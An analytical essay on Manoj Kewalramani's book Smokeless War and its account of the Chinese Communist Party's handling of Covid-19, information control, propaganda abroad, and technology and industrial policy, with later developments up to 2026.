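# Manoj Kewalramani's Smokeless War (2021) on China's power, technology and control of information

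## The author, the book and how it was written

*Smokeless War: China's Quest for Geopolitical Dominance* is a book by Manoj Kewalramani, an Indian analyst of Chinese politics. It describes how the Communist Party of China ("the Party"), which has ruled the country since 1949, handled the first year of Covid-19. It came out in India on 28 June 2021. According to Bloomsbury India's summary, Kewalramani argues that the outbreak threatened the Party's rule and that the leadership tried to turn the crisis into a historic opportunity. One of the leaders' aims was discourse power, the ability to be heard with authority.

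*Smokeless War* is about the pandemic year, and technology is one of its themes. The USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China, lists approaches to new technologies among Kewalramani's research interests in its *Manoj Kewalramani Bio* (2024). But it describes the book as an account of China's political, diplomatic, economic and narrative responses to Covid-19.

### From state television to the People's Daily

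Kewalramani did not train as a China specialist. He took a master's degree in international relations in Britain, worked in Indian television news, and lived in China from 2011 to 2016, as he told Jonathan Landreth in a 2023 interview, *How to read the People's Daily*. He spent his first two years there trading goods, visiting factories and writing freelance. In 2013 he joined China Central Television, the state broadcaster, as a digital editor on its English news service, now called CGTN.

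The job taught him how a political line reaches a newsroom. When mass protests broke out in Hong Kong in 2014, his editors ran nothing for days, and he argued loudly with them about it. He later worked out that the leadership had not yet decided how to present the protests. Once it had, the channel reported on cab drivers losing business. He tells this story in *The China Dude Is in the House*, a 2021 episode of the podcast The Seen and the Unseen. On another occasion, a censor stood behind him and picked out sentences to delete as he and his colleagues typed a health official's answers to the public onto Facebook.

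He left as foreign editors were losing room to object. After working at an Indian news channel, he moved in 2017 to the Takshashila Institution, a policy research centre in Bengaluru, and wrote a weekly newsletter called Eye on China. In April 2020, with a book on the pandemic in mind, he began reading all of the People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper.

This takes him about two and a half hours on an average day. The paper's layout hardly changes. The front page is devoted to the top leaders, above all Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary since 2012, and Kewalramani compares it to a corporate bulletin about the chief executive. The domestic economy, foreign affairs and a page of theory follow. World news comes near the end and is really the only place where he finds bad news, because it concerns other countries. He looks for recurring slogans, the context in which they appear, and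 events the editors have left out.

The paper is written for Party officials. Kewalramani told Landreth that he never had a serious conversation with anyone in China who found it relevant to daily life. He thinks this matters less than it seems to, because other Chinese media repeat the paper's tone, and people who get their news from social media see the same message there.

Kewalramani accepts that Chinese politics is a black box when it comes to senior appointments, but he compares the rest to a stained-glass window, which lets some light through. Outsiders can mostly see official priorities, such as where economic policy is heading or which slogan officials are now supposed to act on. Facts are harder to get. He says that someone who read only the People's Daily would not know that China was having terrible floods, and would see economic figures only for whichever period looked best.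 He therefore checks the paper against data and the work of foreign correspondents.

Timing is even harder to judge from official texts. A few months before China dropped its zero-Covid policy in late 2022, a US commission asked Kewalramani whether protests might end it. He was sceptical and expected a gradual phase-out. The government abandoned the policy within weeks of large protests, and he told Landreth that this left him with egg on his face. Reading official texts closely is probably a good way to learn how firmly the leaders have committed themselves to a policy, but it didn't warn him how quickly they could abandon one.

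### A book written during the events

Kewalramani drew the book's raw material from his newsletter, in which he had recorded events in Wuhan every week since the outbreak began there in January 2020. In April, the city reopened after more than two months of lockdown while other countries were shutting down, and The Economist published an article on whether China was winning. He kept thinking about the question, and on the podcast he recalled breaking it into parts: who is winning, who is "China", and what would victory mean?

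In the same month he watched Xi and the rest of the leadership mourn the dead in public, and saw it as political theatre. In May he wrote about the ceremony in a text on heroes and martyrs, which was the first chapter he finished and is the second in the book. He then spent about a week outlining eight or nine chapters and took the sample to publishers. Bloomsbury wanted a topical book quickly and agreed with him on a deadline of the end of October. He deliberately overran by a month to include the US presidential election, and the last three chapters turned out quite different from his outline.

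The text therefore stops in late November 2020, with Joe Biden elected but not yet in office. When Subhomoy Bhattacharjee reviewed it in *China's changing Party line*, events less than two years old already seemed distant to him. Kewalramani talked a good deal in mid-2021 about that year's G7 and NATO summits and about Beijing's campaign against its technology firms, but he did so in interviews after he had finished writing, so the book can't be credited with those remarks.

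Kewalramani calls the book partly journalistic and partly academic. It records events week by week, uses scholars' frameworks to explain them, and turns to policy analysis in the last few chapters. The notes and reading list are about half as thick as the main text, according to Venkataraman Ganesan's 2021 review, *Smokeless War*. Manoj Joshi, in *Manoj Kewalramani's 'Smokeless War' offers insights into CPC working*, valued the extensive use of Chinese media and Chinese experts. Kewalramani said in 2021 that he still had a lot of Mandarin to learn.

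Only some of the chapter titles and subjects appear in the interviews and reviews. The chapter on censorship is called "Imposing Amnesia", and the last one, on rivalry between China and the West, is "A New Contest". Kewalramani told Landreth that the book also covers economic policy, the quarrel over the origins of the virus, the collapse of relations between Beijing and the Trump administration, and how Chinese analysts interpreted Biden's election.

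The title comes from Chinese official language. Kewalramani told Landreth that the Chinese used "smokeless war" for the fight against the pandemic, and Ganesan traces the phrase to a speech by China's foreign minister. Ganesan also reads it as a battle over narrative and legitimacy, and the subtitle encourages that reading. The published subtitle is "China's Quest for Geopolitical Dominance", but Takshashila's page for the book has "China's Quest for Global Primacy".

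### The Party and the state

Kewalramani writes about a Party-state, meaning the Party and the government organs it directs, treated as a single system of rule. He described its structure on the podcast. Power in the Party actually lies with the Politburo Standing Committee, where the general secretary ranks first. Below it are the Politburo and then the larger Central Committee, which is supposed to be the Party's most powerful body. The government has a parliament, the National People's Congress, and a cabinet, the State Council, led by a premier. Each province likewise has a governor and a Party secretary, who are roughly equal on paper, but the Party secretary matters much more.

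Deng Xiaoping, who led China from the late 1970s, wanted some separation between the Party and the government. The Party was to handle politics and ideology while the government delivered goods and services. Kewalramani thinks this led to better results because officials could consider more than political advantage. By convention, the general secretary was first among equals, and the premier, who ranked second, ran the economy.

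Xi reversed this in two steps. He first used "central leading groups", committees of senior officials that coordinate policy in a given field, to take over decisions that had belonged to the premier and the ministries. He then turned most of these groups into permanent commissions, which also gave him a hold on the government bureaucracy. Kewalramani calls them "state commissions" on the podcast, but the most important ones formally belong to the Party's Central Committee. If anything, this strengthens his point, because the decisions have moved out of the government altogether.

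Kewalramani says Xi tightened control because he took over a Party short of discipline and full of corruption, in which regional leaders could build fiefdoms. The best-known case was Bo Xilai, the Party boss of the city of Chongqing and once a serious rival to Xi, who is now serving a life sentence. Xi believed that tighter control would bring stability. Kewalramani grants that a cynic would see one man putting himself above everything else, and he does not try very hard to decide between the two explanations.

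He is also frank about how little outsiders know. Nobody has published an account of how the Party chose Xi as heir apparent in 2007. Analysts infer the factions at the top from where officials grew up, studied and worked, and from the memoirs of people who left. Kewalramani's claims about institutions are therefore better supported than his or anyone else's claims about the bargaining inside them.

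### Wealth, power and the three stages

Chinese strategists use the term "comprehensive national power" for a state's total economic, military, technological, political and cultural strength. The term fits what Kewalramani describes, but there is little sign that he builds the book on it. In the podcast he says "national power". The long passages that Ganesan quotes from the book do not contain the fuller term, and neither Joshi nor Bhattacharjee attributes it to him. It may still appear somewhere in the book's 338 pages, but on this evidence it is best treated as the strategists' term rather than his own concept.

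Kewalramani described his general view of power in an interview with the news agency IANS, which Vishnu Makhijani published as *China eyes strategic opportunity in its exercise of power*. Power, he said, is the "core currency" of international affairs. States have no ruler above them and seek power for their own security. Values can restrain them only when a state with economic and military strength backs those values. He applied this to India as much as to China. In the 1950s, he said, China's leaders pursued hard power while India's relied on peace and diplomacy, and neither had much success at first. China later pulled ahead by opening up to foreign capital, technology and talent, spending more on education, health and research, and putting part of the new wealth into its armed forces.

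The ambition is much older than the Party. On the podcast, Kewalramani starts the story in 1839, with the First Opium War and the foreign invasions and forced concessions that followed. Educated Chinese argued over why the country had become so weak. Some blamed closed minds, some corruption, and others a tradition of government that prized literary learning and Confucian nobility over practical strength. The debate produced a goal, fuqiang, or "wealth and power", which the self-strengthening movement pursued through industry and technology in the later nineteenth century, despite considerable resistance.

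The last dynasty fell in 1911, and warlords fought over much of the country. After the First World War the victors handed Germany's concessions in Shandong province to Japan, and in May 1919 students protested. Many of the Party's later leaders came out of that movement. As Kewalramani tells it, they had watched the revolution in Russia and saw Marxism-Leninism as a way to organise a divided society and make it strong. They came to power as nationalists and revolutionaries, and Mao Zedong's government showed both impulses. It tested a nuclear bomb in 1964 and worked on missiles and satellites. It also launched the Great Leap Forward, a rush to raise industrial output that extended to backyard furnaces and ended in famine.

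The Party now tells its own history in three stages: China stood up under Mao, grew rich in the reform decades that Deng began, and is becoming strong under Xi. Kewalramani presents this as the official version, but his own account does not fit it neatly. The pursuit of hard power was well under way in the first stage. He also writes that foreign policy turned more assertive around 2007 and 2008, when the financial crisis shook the West's standing, some years before Xi took office. He quotes Wang Qishan, later China's vice-president, telling the American Henry Paulson that the United States had once been China's teacher and no longer was.

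The third stage changes how wealth and power relate. Deng held that poverty was not socialism, and for a generation officials would try almost anything that made money. Kewalramani said on the podcast that becoming strong need not mean becoming richer. The Party now expects private companies to use the capacity they built in the second stage for the Party's aims, even if this reduces profit and efficiency. His example was the crackdown on technology firms.

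## How the Party controls information at home and abroad

### Wuhan, January 2020

On 3 January 2020, police in Wuhan summoned Li Wenliang, an eye doctor at the city's Central Hospital, according to Sapiens' *How Dr. Li Wenliang Went From a Whistleblower to a National Hero*. He had sent a message about a new illness to a private group on the messaging service WeChat, and someone had made it public. The police reprimanded him for "making false comments" and "spreading rumors", according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Mourning Li Wenliang, the Whistleblower of COVID-19, on the Chinese Internet*. He was one of eight doctors in the city who got into trouble for discussing the outbreak.

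Wuhan was not locked down for almost another three weeks, a delay Kewalramani documents in the book and discussed on The Seen and the Unseen. Central health officials discussed the outbreak with local ones on 14 January. A team from Beijing reached Wuhan on about the 17th or 18th, spent a day there and in effect recommended a lockdown. City officials were holding New Year banquets in the same period. Xi first commented publicly on 20 January, Gulf Times reported. The lockdown began on the 23rd.

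Xi chaired a meeting of the Politburo Standing Committee on 25 January and then disappeared from the front page of the People's Daily for about a week, which Kewalramani says almost never happens. On 15 February the Party journal Qiushi published a speech that Xi had given to the committee behind closed doors on 3 February. In the English version, Qiushi's *Remarks on Novel Coronavirus Response* (2020), Xi says that he "set requirements for disease prevention and control" at a meeting on 7 January, and that on 22 January he told Hubei, the province around Wuhan, to stop people leaving. The South China Morning Post pointed out that the 7 January meeting was almost two weeks before the authorities announced that the virus was spreading between people. The Japan Times (2020) said the speech's release appeared to be an attempt to calm public anger.

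Kewalramani thinks the claim that Xi took charge on 7 January damages him whether or not it is true. If it is true, Xi knew about the outbreak for sixteen days before the lockdown, so he is partly responsible for the delay and the Party can't blame it all on local officials for withholding information from Beijing. If it is false, the Party rewrote the record in February. Kewalramani leans towards the second explanation, calling the claim "a bit of a post-fact correction". The Week's *Why Xi's 'defensive' coronavirus speech could backfire* raised a similar risk at the time.

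The published speech gives no details of what Xi asked for on 7 January, so a third possibility is that he heard a mild version of the news and gave a routine instruction, which officials later presented as leadership. The claim would then be true but mean very little, and the blame would fall on Xi and on whoever briefed him. Outsiders can't settle this without the minutes. But central health officials were discussing the outbreak by 14 January, so local concealment is a poor explanation for the last nine days.

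### Why bad news travels slowly

The book explains the earlier part of the delay with the idea of fragmented authoritarianism. Scholars who hold this view argue that power in China is split among levels and departments of government, and that this distorts the information reaching the top.

Kewalramani explained on the podcast The Seen and the Unseen why local officials underreport bad news. A local official's superiors tell him to put growth, jobs and stability first, and they judge him on the results. He does whatever improves the figures, including building things nobody needs, because construction adds to GDP. Bad news makes him look bad, so he reports as little of it as he can. He also expects to move to another post in a few years and can leave the problem to his successor. His superior has the same reasons to soften the report before passing it up. Departments also keep information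 from one another. As a result, the leaders in Beijing may know less about a city than its hospital staff do.

Xi has responded with discipline, replacing officials and changing their incentives, partly to get better information. Kewalramani takes Wuhan as evidence that this had failed. It may have made things worse, since harsher punishment gives officials more reason to fear reporting honestly. The Party repeatedly told officials in public not to falsify data, which, as Kewalramani says, it would only do if it expected them to falsify it.

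Later in the pandemic, the same incentives led local governments to overreact. Kewalramani (2022), in *Testimony before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, cited a Bloomberg tally of disciplinary cases against more than 4,000 officials over 51 local outbreaks. Because an outbreak could now end a career, local governments closed restaurants and blocked motorways without permission, and in early 2022 the central authorities had to tell them to stop. Fragmented authoritarianism can explain why officials did too little in January 2020 and too much two years later, but it predicts which mistake they will make only if you already know what Beijing is punishing.

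Social media gives the leadership another source of information. For the first week or ten days of the lockdown, censors left a surprising amount of anger and reporting online. Drawing on the work of the political scientist Maria Repnikova, Kewalramani suspects that the leaders wanted to find out what local officials weren't telling them and to let people vent. He admits that the censors may simply have been on holiday for Chinese New Year. They began deleting far more in early February.

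### Heroes and offenders

Li caught the virus and died on the night of 6 February. Reports of his death appeared and then vanished. The book quotes an unnamed hospital source, cited by Al Jazeera, who said that "pressure from the leaders" made doctors put Li on life support after his heart had stopped. This is a serious charge, and one anonymous source is thin evidence for it. The public reaction is much better documented. Tributes filled Chinese social media, and people used emoticons to get past the censors and saved articles as PDFs before they disappeared.

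The Party then claimed Li as its own. After an official investigation, China's National Supervisory Commission ordered the Wuhan authorities to punish the police station that had mistreated him, Just Security reported. Propaganda officials accused "hostile forces" of presenting him as a hero who had confronted the system, and stressed that he was a Party member. They could thus admit that Li had been wronged without blaming anyone above the local police.

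In his 3 February speech, Xi asked for "moving stories" from the front line and asked officials to deal with people who spread rumours. In his testimony, Kewalramani distinguishes "soft" measures, such as favourable coverage, from "hard" ones, such as censorship, prosecution and disinformation.

As part of the soft effort, more than 300 journalists from Party and state media went to Wuhan and the rest of Hubei, and a collection of their stories came out by late February. One story in the English edition follows a truck driver rushing a component to a hospital under construction. In another, a woman who can't reach her parents gets a restaurant to take them food. The hero often turns out to be a Party member. Repnikova and a co-author call this technique "authoritarian participatory persuasion 2.0", because ordinary people help make the propaganda. Kewalramani thinks it works because the feelings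 are real. Readers who see the epidemic as a shared tragedy are less inclined to blame the government for it.

The Party took harsh measures against people whose records of the outbreak differed from its own. A court sentenced the citizen journalist Zhang Zhan to four years in prison for her reporting on the outbreak, and people linked to Terminus 2049, an online archive of deleted articles, also received sentences. The book gives more space to three critics from inside the establishment, and a reviewer quotes these passages at length.

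Kewalramani recounts what happened to three critics of Xi. Xu Zhangrun, a law professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, blamed Xi and his circle for "systemic impotence at every level". In July 2020, police from the distant city of Chengdu took him from his home on suspicion of soliciting prostitutes, an accusation his friends and family dismissed as absurd. The police released him after six days, and the university sacked him. Ren Zhiqiang, a property tycoon, watched Xi address 170,000 officials by video on 23 February 2020 and wrote that he saw a naked "clown" who insisted on remaining emperor. The Party expelled him, and a court sentenced him to 18 years in prison on corruption charges. Cai Xia, a retired professor at the Central Party School, which trains senior officials, was abroad when she called the Party a "political zombie" and demanded Xi's removal. The Party expelled her too.

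Ren explained the delay differently, writing that officials wouldn't dare admit the epidemic to the public "without the king's command". On the fragmented view, bad news never reaches the top. Ren thought officials were waiting for permission to release it, which would put more of the responsibility on Xi. The meeting on 14 January fits his explanation at least as well as the fragmented view.

The Party doesn't fully control the nationalism it encourages. Nationalists attacked the novelist Fang Fang, who published a diary from Wuhan during the lockdown, even though she at one point welcomed Beijing's takeover of the response. The Global Times, a nationalist Party newspaper, struggled with the nationalist mood and then, by Kewalramani's account, gave in to it.

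### Why a one-party state needs a story

The host of The Seen and the Unseen asked Kewalramani why a party that never faces an election cares so much about its story. He answered that a democracy survives when its government falls, but China's political system would fall with the Party. People push back over polluted water or seized land, and ambitious politicians can exploit their anger, as Bo Xilai did in Chongqing. The Party therefore wants people to believe that it deserves to rule.

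In the 1990s and 2000s, the Party mostly promised Chinese citizens opportunity. Kewalramani finds its message under Xi more nationalistic: China's system works, Western countries are envious and their systems are failing, and China, once wronged by foreigners, is taking back its place. Xi also promises to deal with everyday problems such as pollution, medical costs and financial risk.

Discourse power, or *huayuquan* in Chinese, extends this effort to foreign audiences. Chinese writers rank it alongside military and economic power, according to *Power to Prevail*, a 2021 brief from the Indian defence institute MP-IDSA. Kewalramani explains it with the phrase "human rights". Most people take the phrase to mean limits on the state and the dignity of the individual, which already puts the Party in the wrong. Chinese leaders believe American military and economic strength helped spread this meaning,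 and they want other countries to accept their own definition as equally legitimate. In his view, the aim is mainly defensive. The Party wants to govern in its own way without Western pressure, and doesn't necessarily want to convert anyone.

The Party also fears Western ideas at home. In April 2013, a few months after Xi took over, its General Office issued a confidential notice now known as Document No. 9. It listed seven "false ideological trends, positions, and activities". Of these, the book mentions Western constitutional democracy, a civil society based on individual rights, and the belief that freedom, democracy and human rights are universal values. A Chinese-language magazine in the United States obtained and printed the text. ChinaFile's *Document 9* (2013), which translates it, expresses confidence that it is genuine but leaves open whether it reflected the view of the whole leadership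 or of one faction. That doubt has mostly gone, and ChinaFile's *Document 9, 10 Years Later* (2023) treats the notice as an early statement of the main themes of Xi's rule, including Party control of all media messaging.

The Party's alternative is the core socialist values, a list of twelve that dates from the end of Hu Jintao's time as leader. The list divides them into national, social and individual values, and Kewalramani argued on the podcast that a value's group affects how the law treats it. If freedom is only an individual value, for example, he said you can be free at home, but a court will put the good of society first whenever the two conflict.

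The official list actually puts freedom in the social group, with equality, justice and the rule of law. The individual values are patriotism, dedication, integrity and friendliness. The example therefore fails, and by its own logic freedom should be strongly protected. His broader argument doesn't depend on this example. The Party decides what each word means and then writes the values into legislation, as the book documents using research by Delia Lin and Susan Trevaskes.

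Chinese rules on artificial intelligence, all later than the book, are a clearer example. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require companies that offer such services to the public to uphold the core socialist values and prevent output that incites people to overthrow the socialist system. Labelling rules from the internet regulator and three other agencies took effect on 1 September 2025. Providers must now put visible labels on much AI-generated material and hidden ones in the file data, and platforms must check for them. Other governments also want labels as a defence against fakes, so this requirement isn't censorship in itself, but it makes material easier to trace in a country where spreading rumours can lead to arrest.

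The book discusses AI much less. The published excerpt *Press junkets, ads in foreign newspapers* reports that in January 2019 Xi told the Politburo to use big data and AI to make propaganda more efficient. Kewalramani mentions this as one of several instructions and doesn't build a theory on it.

### Carrying the message abroad

Most of the excerpt from Smokeless War is about the organisations that carry the Party's message. In 2018 the leadership tightened its control of the propaganda system and merged the three main state broadcasters into Voice of China, a group aimed at foreign audiences. Chinese organisations invest in foreign media, place paid inserts in foreign newspapers and fund journalists' trips to China. The Belt and Road News Network, named after China's overseas infrastructure programme, links 182 media organisations from 86 countries. The Party planned to invite 15,000 members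 of foreign political parties to China over five years. By March 2020, Chinese officials headed four of the UN's fifteen specialised agencies.

These figures measure effort, which may not persuade anyone. Kewalramani calls the pandemic an "acid test" of the whole apparatus. Italy was one of the first places where China tried out this apparatus.

When Chinese medical teams arrived in Italy, the Chinese side streamed the landing live. Members of the Italian parliament received copies of Cinitalia, a bilingual magazine from Chinese state media, and the embassy circulated drawings of Chinese and Italian medics carrying their countries through the crisis together. Kewalramani writes that two Chinese foreign ministry spokespeople, Hua Chunying and Zhao Lijian, then shared doctored videos that appeared to show Italians chanting "Grazie, Cina!" and clapping to the Chinese national anthem.

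The Netherlands, Spain, Turkey, India and the Czech Republic were among the countries that soon complained of faulty test kits or poor masks from China. In early April, government spokeswoman Hua played down the complaints, attacking "irresponsible" reporting of "so-called quality problems". But the government also tightened product certification and the supervision of manufacturers to fix the problem.

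Hua and Zhao became the best-known "wolf warriors", diplomats whose aggressive style is named after two Chinese action films. The Chinese embassy in France accused people there of deliberately letting patients die. Officials suggested that the virus might be an American weapon, and treated criticism of the Party as racism against Chinese people. The book also describes Donald Trump and his secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, changing their account of what evidence they had on the virus's origins, and it documents real racism against people of Asian descent.

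Kewalramani thinks all this aggression was self-defeating abroad, and he explains it by its rewards at home. A combative diplomat pleases his superiors, and quarrels with foreigners strengthen the nationalism that supports the Party. Joshi's review goes further, inferring that the leaders most need to win over the Chinese public. If he is right, anger in Paris or Prague is weak evidence that the campaign failed. Opinion abroad was also less uniform than Western headlines suggested. Kewalramani told Landreth that the polls in which China is very unpopular cover only 15 to 17 countries, and that China still has a lot of influence in the developing world.

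### Containment and a sudden reversal

The state's control of information did so much harm in January 2020 that its later success against Covid-19 needs explaining. The book's best example of that success is the response to an outbreak in Beijing that June. Official data recorded 256 infections in the city between 11 and 24 June, and by the end of that period around 3.2 million people had taken a test. By 7 July there were no new cases.

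These are the government's own numbers, and Kewalramani doesn't take such figures at face value. In his testimony, he says the official death toll of 5,226 in July 2022 probably resulted from "serious undercounting". Johns Hopkins University's estimate was about 14,600. The early success was still real, since he points out that even ten times that number would be far below the reported deaths in the United States, India or Britain.

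In Wuhan, secrecy did most damage while the leaders needed someone below them to volunteer bad news. Once they had decided to fight the virus, mass testing gave them information that didn't depend on nervous officials reporting it, and they could punish anyone who let an outbreak grow. The state's weakness was in noticing the problem, and a state can be bad at that but still very good at carrying out orders.

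The Party then became politically committed to its success against Covid. It presented low deaths as proof that its system was morally better than the West's, and a People's Daily article in May 2022 called living with the virus "an extreme irresponsibility". Even so, the official position shifted somewhat. That month Shanghai declared that it had stopped community spread, although people in quarantine were still testing positive, and the newspaper later explained that zero-Covid did not mean zero infections. Kewalramani noticed the change and expected more like it after the Party congress that autumn.

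Kewalramani wrongly forecast a gradual phase-out of zero-Covid because of how he had analysed support for the policy. He thought it rested on faith in Xi, fear of him and the "fruits" it delivered, such as safety and growth. Faith and fear seemed secure to him, so he saw only the fruits as open to debate. Protests broke out in several cities in late November 2022, and on 7 December the government dropped most of the restrictions.

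Kewalramani had assumed that Xi's personal stake in zero-Covid would slow any retreat from it. It may have done so for much of 2022, when the policy was already doing serious damage. But a leadership that controls the media can change course without first winning a public argument, and the power that had kept the policy in place also made it easy to drop. The protests may have mattered less than the Omicron variant, which was spreading faster than testing and quarantine could contain it. The official story constrained the leaders less than he had thought, though it still limited what others could say. In 2023 he told Landreth that people in China found it hard to criticise zero-Covid even after the government had abandoned it.

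## National power and technology: the argument and what followed

The testing and tracing that ended outbreaks like the one in Beijing also let the state track where people had been and whom they had met. P.S. Raghavan, a former Indian diplomat who reviewed *Smokeless War* in Outlook India's *Characters In Mandarin*, credits restrictions and "tracking protocols" with stopping the virus, and makes his own prediction that the surveillance techniques will be used for other purposes. Kewalramani's remarks are more general. He acknowledged on The Seen and the Unseen that containment had reduced people's privacy, and he told Landreth in 2023 that the pandemic had strengthened the state "in every sense", including in privacy and industrial policy. He didn't think this was unique to China. Indians used a government app that asked about their health and traced their contacts by Bluetooth, and he recalled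 no protests against it.

Raghavan was right, at least for a while. In June 2022, officials in the city of Zhengzhou turned the health codes of more than 1,300 bank depositors red, which kept them from travelling to protest over their frozen savings. The authorities punished five officials. China shut down its travel-tracking app that December as it ended zero-Covid, but by then local officials knew they could use a health measure to stop a protest.

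### A recovery that favoured firms

By Raghavan's figures, China's economy shrank by nearly 7% in the first quarter of 2020 and was growing by about 5% in the third. Kewalramani looked at who had gained, and in a passage Bhattacharjee quotes, he writes that most of the people who bore the losses were "neither being employed nor supported appropriately" by social security. He cites Li Keqiang, then the premier, who said that more than 600 million people had monthly incomes of barely 1,000 yuan, too little to rent a room in a Chinese city. Kewalramani connects the government's choice to support businesses more than people with perceptions of "exacerbating inequality". A remedy would require structural reform and, implicitly, "a shift in political power".

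In the same year the leadership adopted "dual circulation", a policy of relying more on home demand and production while still trading abroad. Joshi explains that Chinese consumers were meant to spend more, leading producers to make better goods that they could also export. He compares the policy to *atmanirbharta*, the Hindi word for self-reliance, and argues that China was pulling away from the world economy at least as much as the United States was pushing it away. He also warns that the policy would be hard to carry out because it needed households with money to spend, and the recovery had left many without it.

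The policy was also a defence against losing access to foreign technology. China's leaders expected the United States and its allies to deny them what they needed to become a wealthy superpower, according to Noema's *China's Radical New Vision Of Globalization*. Kewalramani gave the same explanation on the podcast. In April 2020 Xi spoke about "bottleneck" technologies, which other countries could withhold to coerce China. He wanted to reduce China's dependence on the outside world and make the outside world more dependent on China. Kewalramani counts such coercion among Xi's worst fears, and Donald Trump had already used it against China. Adam Segal pointed out in China Leadership Monitor that the plan went well beyond computer chips. Beijing intended to raise research spending by more than 7% a year, and the share going to basic research from 6% to more than 8%.

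The two halves of dual circulation have fared very differently. According to *Previewing China's 15th Five-Year Plan*, a 2026 paper from Kewalramani's own Takshashila Institution, households' share of national income has been declining, firms keep more than the global norm, and the government deliberately maintains this to keep investment high. By the end of 2025, China had gone through eleven quarters of falling prices. Self-reliance, however, has become a higher priority. In October 2025, Sylvia Ma of the South China Morning Post reported that the leadership had made technological self-reliance a major goal of a five-year plan for the first time in at least a decade. The political scientist Minxin Pei finds the new plan much the same in substance as the last one, and traces its security-centred approach to October 2020 in *Same Strategy, But Different Emphasis* (2025). Kewalramani was therefore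 writing about a lasting change of direction, which wasn't obvious in the middle of an emergency.

### The air conditioner

Beijing halted the share sale of Ant Group, an affiliate of the e-commerce company Alibaba, in November 2020, just as Kewalramani was finishing his manuscript. Its campaign against large technology firms soon spread beyond Ant. Kewalramani explains the campaign in the podcast, recorded in June 2021, not in the book.

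He saw two motives. The first was political. He said governments in the United States and India were also struggling with big technology companies over who holds power, because such companies can organise people and resources well enough to challenge a government, and the Party would not allow that. The second was to redirect money. Xi believes the Party's policies allowed Alibaba, Tencent and others to grow rich, and he wants them to spend that wealth on strategic technology.

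Kewalramani illustrated the second motive with an imaginary AI company. It could spend ten years on fundamental research, and perhaps achieve a breakthrough and make some money by licensing it. Or it could use existing research to build an air conditioner that recognises a customer's face when he walks into the room and switches to 23 degrees. The air conditioner would sell, so the company would profit, the customer would be more comfortable and the government would collect more tax, but the product would be "useless" in the contest with other states. A company that cares about profit will choose the air conditioner. Xi concludes that the market won't fund the research he needs, so he makes companies do it.

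The first half of this is standard economics. Firms tend to spend too little on basic research because competitors can use the results, so governments usually fund it themselves. In Kewalramani's account, Xi goes further and conscripts the firms. The podcast's host, Amit Varma, objected that getting rich and getting strong normally go together, and suggested the Party was growing stronger to the country's detriment. Kewalramani thought Xi was willing to accept that.

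Face recognition was a poor example, because the Chinese police use it heavily, and a company that improves it for air conditioners is also improving it for street cameras. Beijing has since become keener on consumer products. The official headline for the Politburo's April 2025 study session on AI included a call for the country to be "strongly oriented toward applications", in the translation published as CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). Later that year the cabinet issued a plan to spread AI through the whole economy and society, which CSET's *Opinions of the State Council on Deepening the Implementation* (2025) translates. The products the plan promotes include smart homes.

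His broader point holds up better. At the same session Xi called for better Chinese AI chips and software, and developing these is the sort of slow, risky work Kewalramani had in mind. RAND, an American research organisation, finds that industrial policy under Xi has shifted from growth and catching up towards national security, self-reliance and leadership at the frontier. It counts 18 instruments that the Party-state uses to set priorities, move money and discipline firms.

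### Inequality, control or strategy

In his review, Bhattacharjee reads the crackdown differently. Drawing on the book's pages on inequality, he finds it "easy to guess" why Xi was happy to cut into technology investors' wealth: it would please people on the lowest incomes. He also guesses that the leadership put the burden on entrepreneurs because real redistribution would have meant sharing political power.

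These explanations can each be partly true, but they predict different things. If Xi mainly wanted to appease the poor, some of the money should have reached them, and the government should then have raised wages or welfare. If he wanted strategic research, companies making chips and robots should have done better than those selling online games and takeaway meals. If he wanted obedience, firms should have returned to favour once they submitted, whatever they made.

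There is some evidence for Bhattacharjee's view. In September 2021 Alibaba pledged 100 billion yuan to "common prosperity", Xi's slogan for reducing inequality. That year the government also cracked down on private tutoring companies, whose fees were a burden on parents and which were clearly not rivals to the Party. But the money fell well short of a new deal for households. The Takshashila Institution paper quotes Xi warning against a "welfarism" that encourages laziness. It dates the speech to August 2019, but the committee he was addressing held that meeting, its tenth, in August 2021, with common prosperity on the agenda. So Xi was telling officials not to promise people too much at the same time as the crackdown was at its height.

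Evidence for Kewalramani's two motives came on 17 February 2025, when Xi held a symposium for leading entrepreneurs, the first of its kind in about six years. Private business had lost confidence after the crackdowns, and the success of the AI company DeepSeek had just begun to restore it, according to China Policy's *Xi chairs symposium on private enterprise*. Fortune (2025), citing official accounts, reported that six executives spoke. Five came from Huawei, the carmaker BYD, a semiconductor company, the robot maker Unitree and the electronics company Xiaomi, and the sixth ran New Hope, an agricultural business. The heads of Tencent and the delivery company Meituan attended but did not speak, and neither did Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, who had mostly stayed out of sight since 2020.

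The choice of speakers fits the strategic motive well, and Ma's return fits the political one. A commentary in The Japan Times (2025) describes Beijing as treating private innovation as one of the "levers of state power". Not everyone expected the warmth to last. Li Yuan, in *Is Xi's Sudden Embrace of Business for Real?*, reported that the meeting had lifted Hong Kong's stock market to a three-year high but had left people in China uncertain.

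In April 2026 the government blocked the American company Meta from buying Manus, a developer of AI agents, and ordered the parties to undo the deal, as ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026) notes. The decision showed how much control the government had kept. Manus had Chinese founders but had moved to Singapore. It had built its product largely on other companies' models, so by the logic of the air conditioner, Beijing should have considered it worthless. Control explains the decision more easily than basic research or inequality does.

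DeepSeek is evidence against the claim that Xi has to force firms into research. It grew out of a hedge fund, which paid for expensive work on AI models with its own money. The state embraced the company after it succeeded. Government pressure may have pushed some older firms into research, but nobody has shown how much of it they would have done anyway.

### Circles of trust

In the 2021 interview with Makhijani, Kewalramani said that China's rise and actions were giving new momentum to countries that wanted to balance against it. They were making supply chains more resilient, reducing their economic dependence on China and forming "circles of trust" in core technologies. He thought much of this would have happened anyway, but more slowly and less fiercely. On the podcast he called this Xi's biggest failure.

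Kewalramani described a circle of trust as a group of countries that buy critical goods from one another so that an opponent can't use those goods against them. Most trade falls outside it. He had no objection to Chinese curtains, shoes or even phones, but he asked whether India should buy its core 5G network from a Chinese company. India also got 75 to 80% of its active pharmaceutical ingredients from China and would need years to replace that supply. The idea departs, as he says, from the older view that every country should make what it makes most efficiently.

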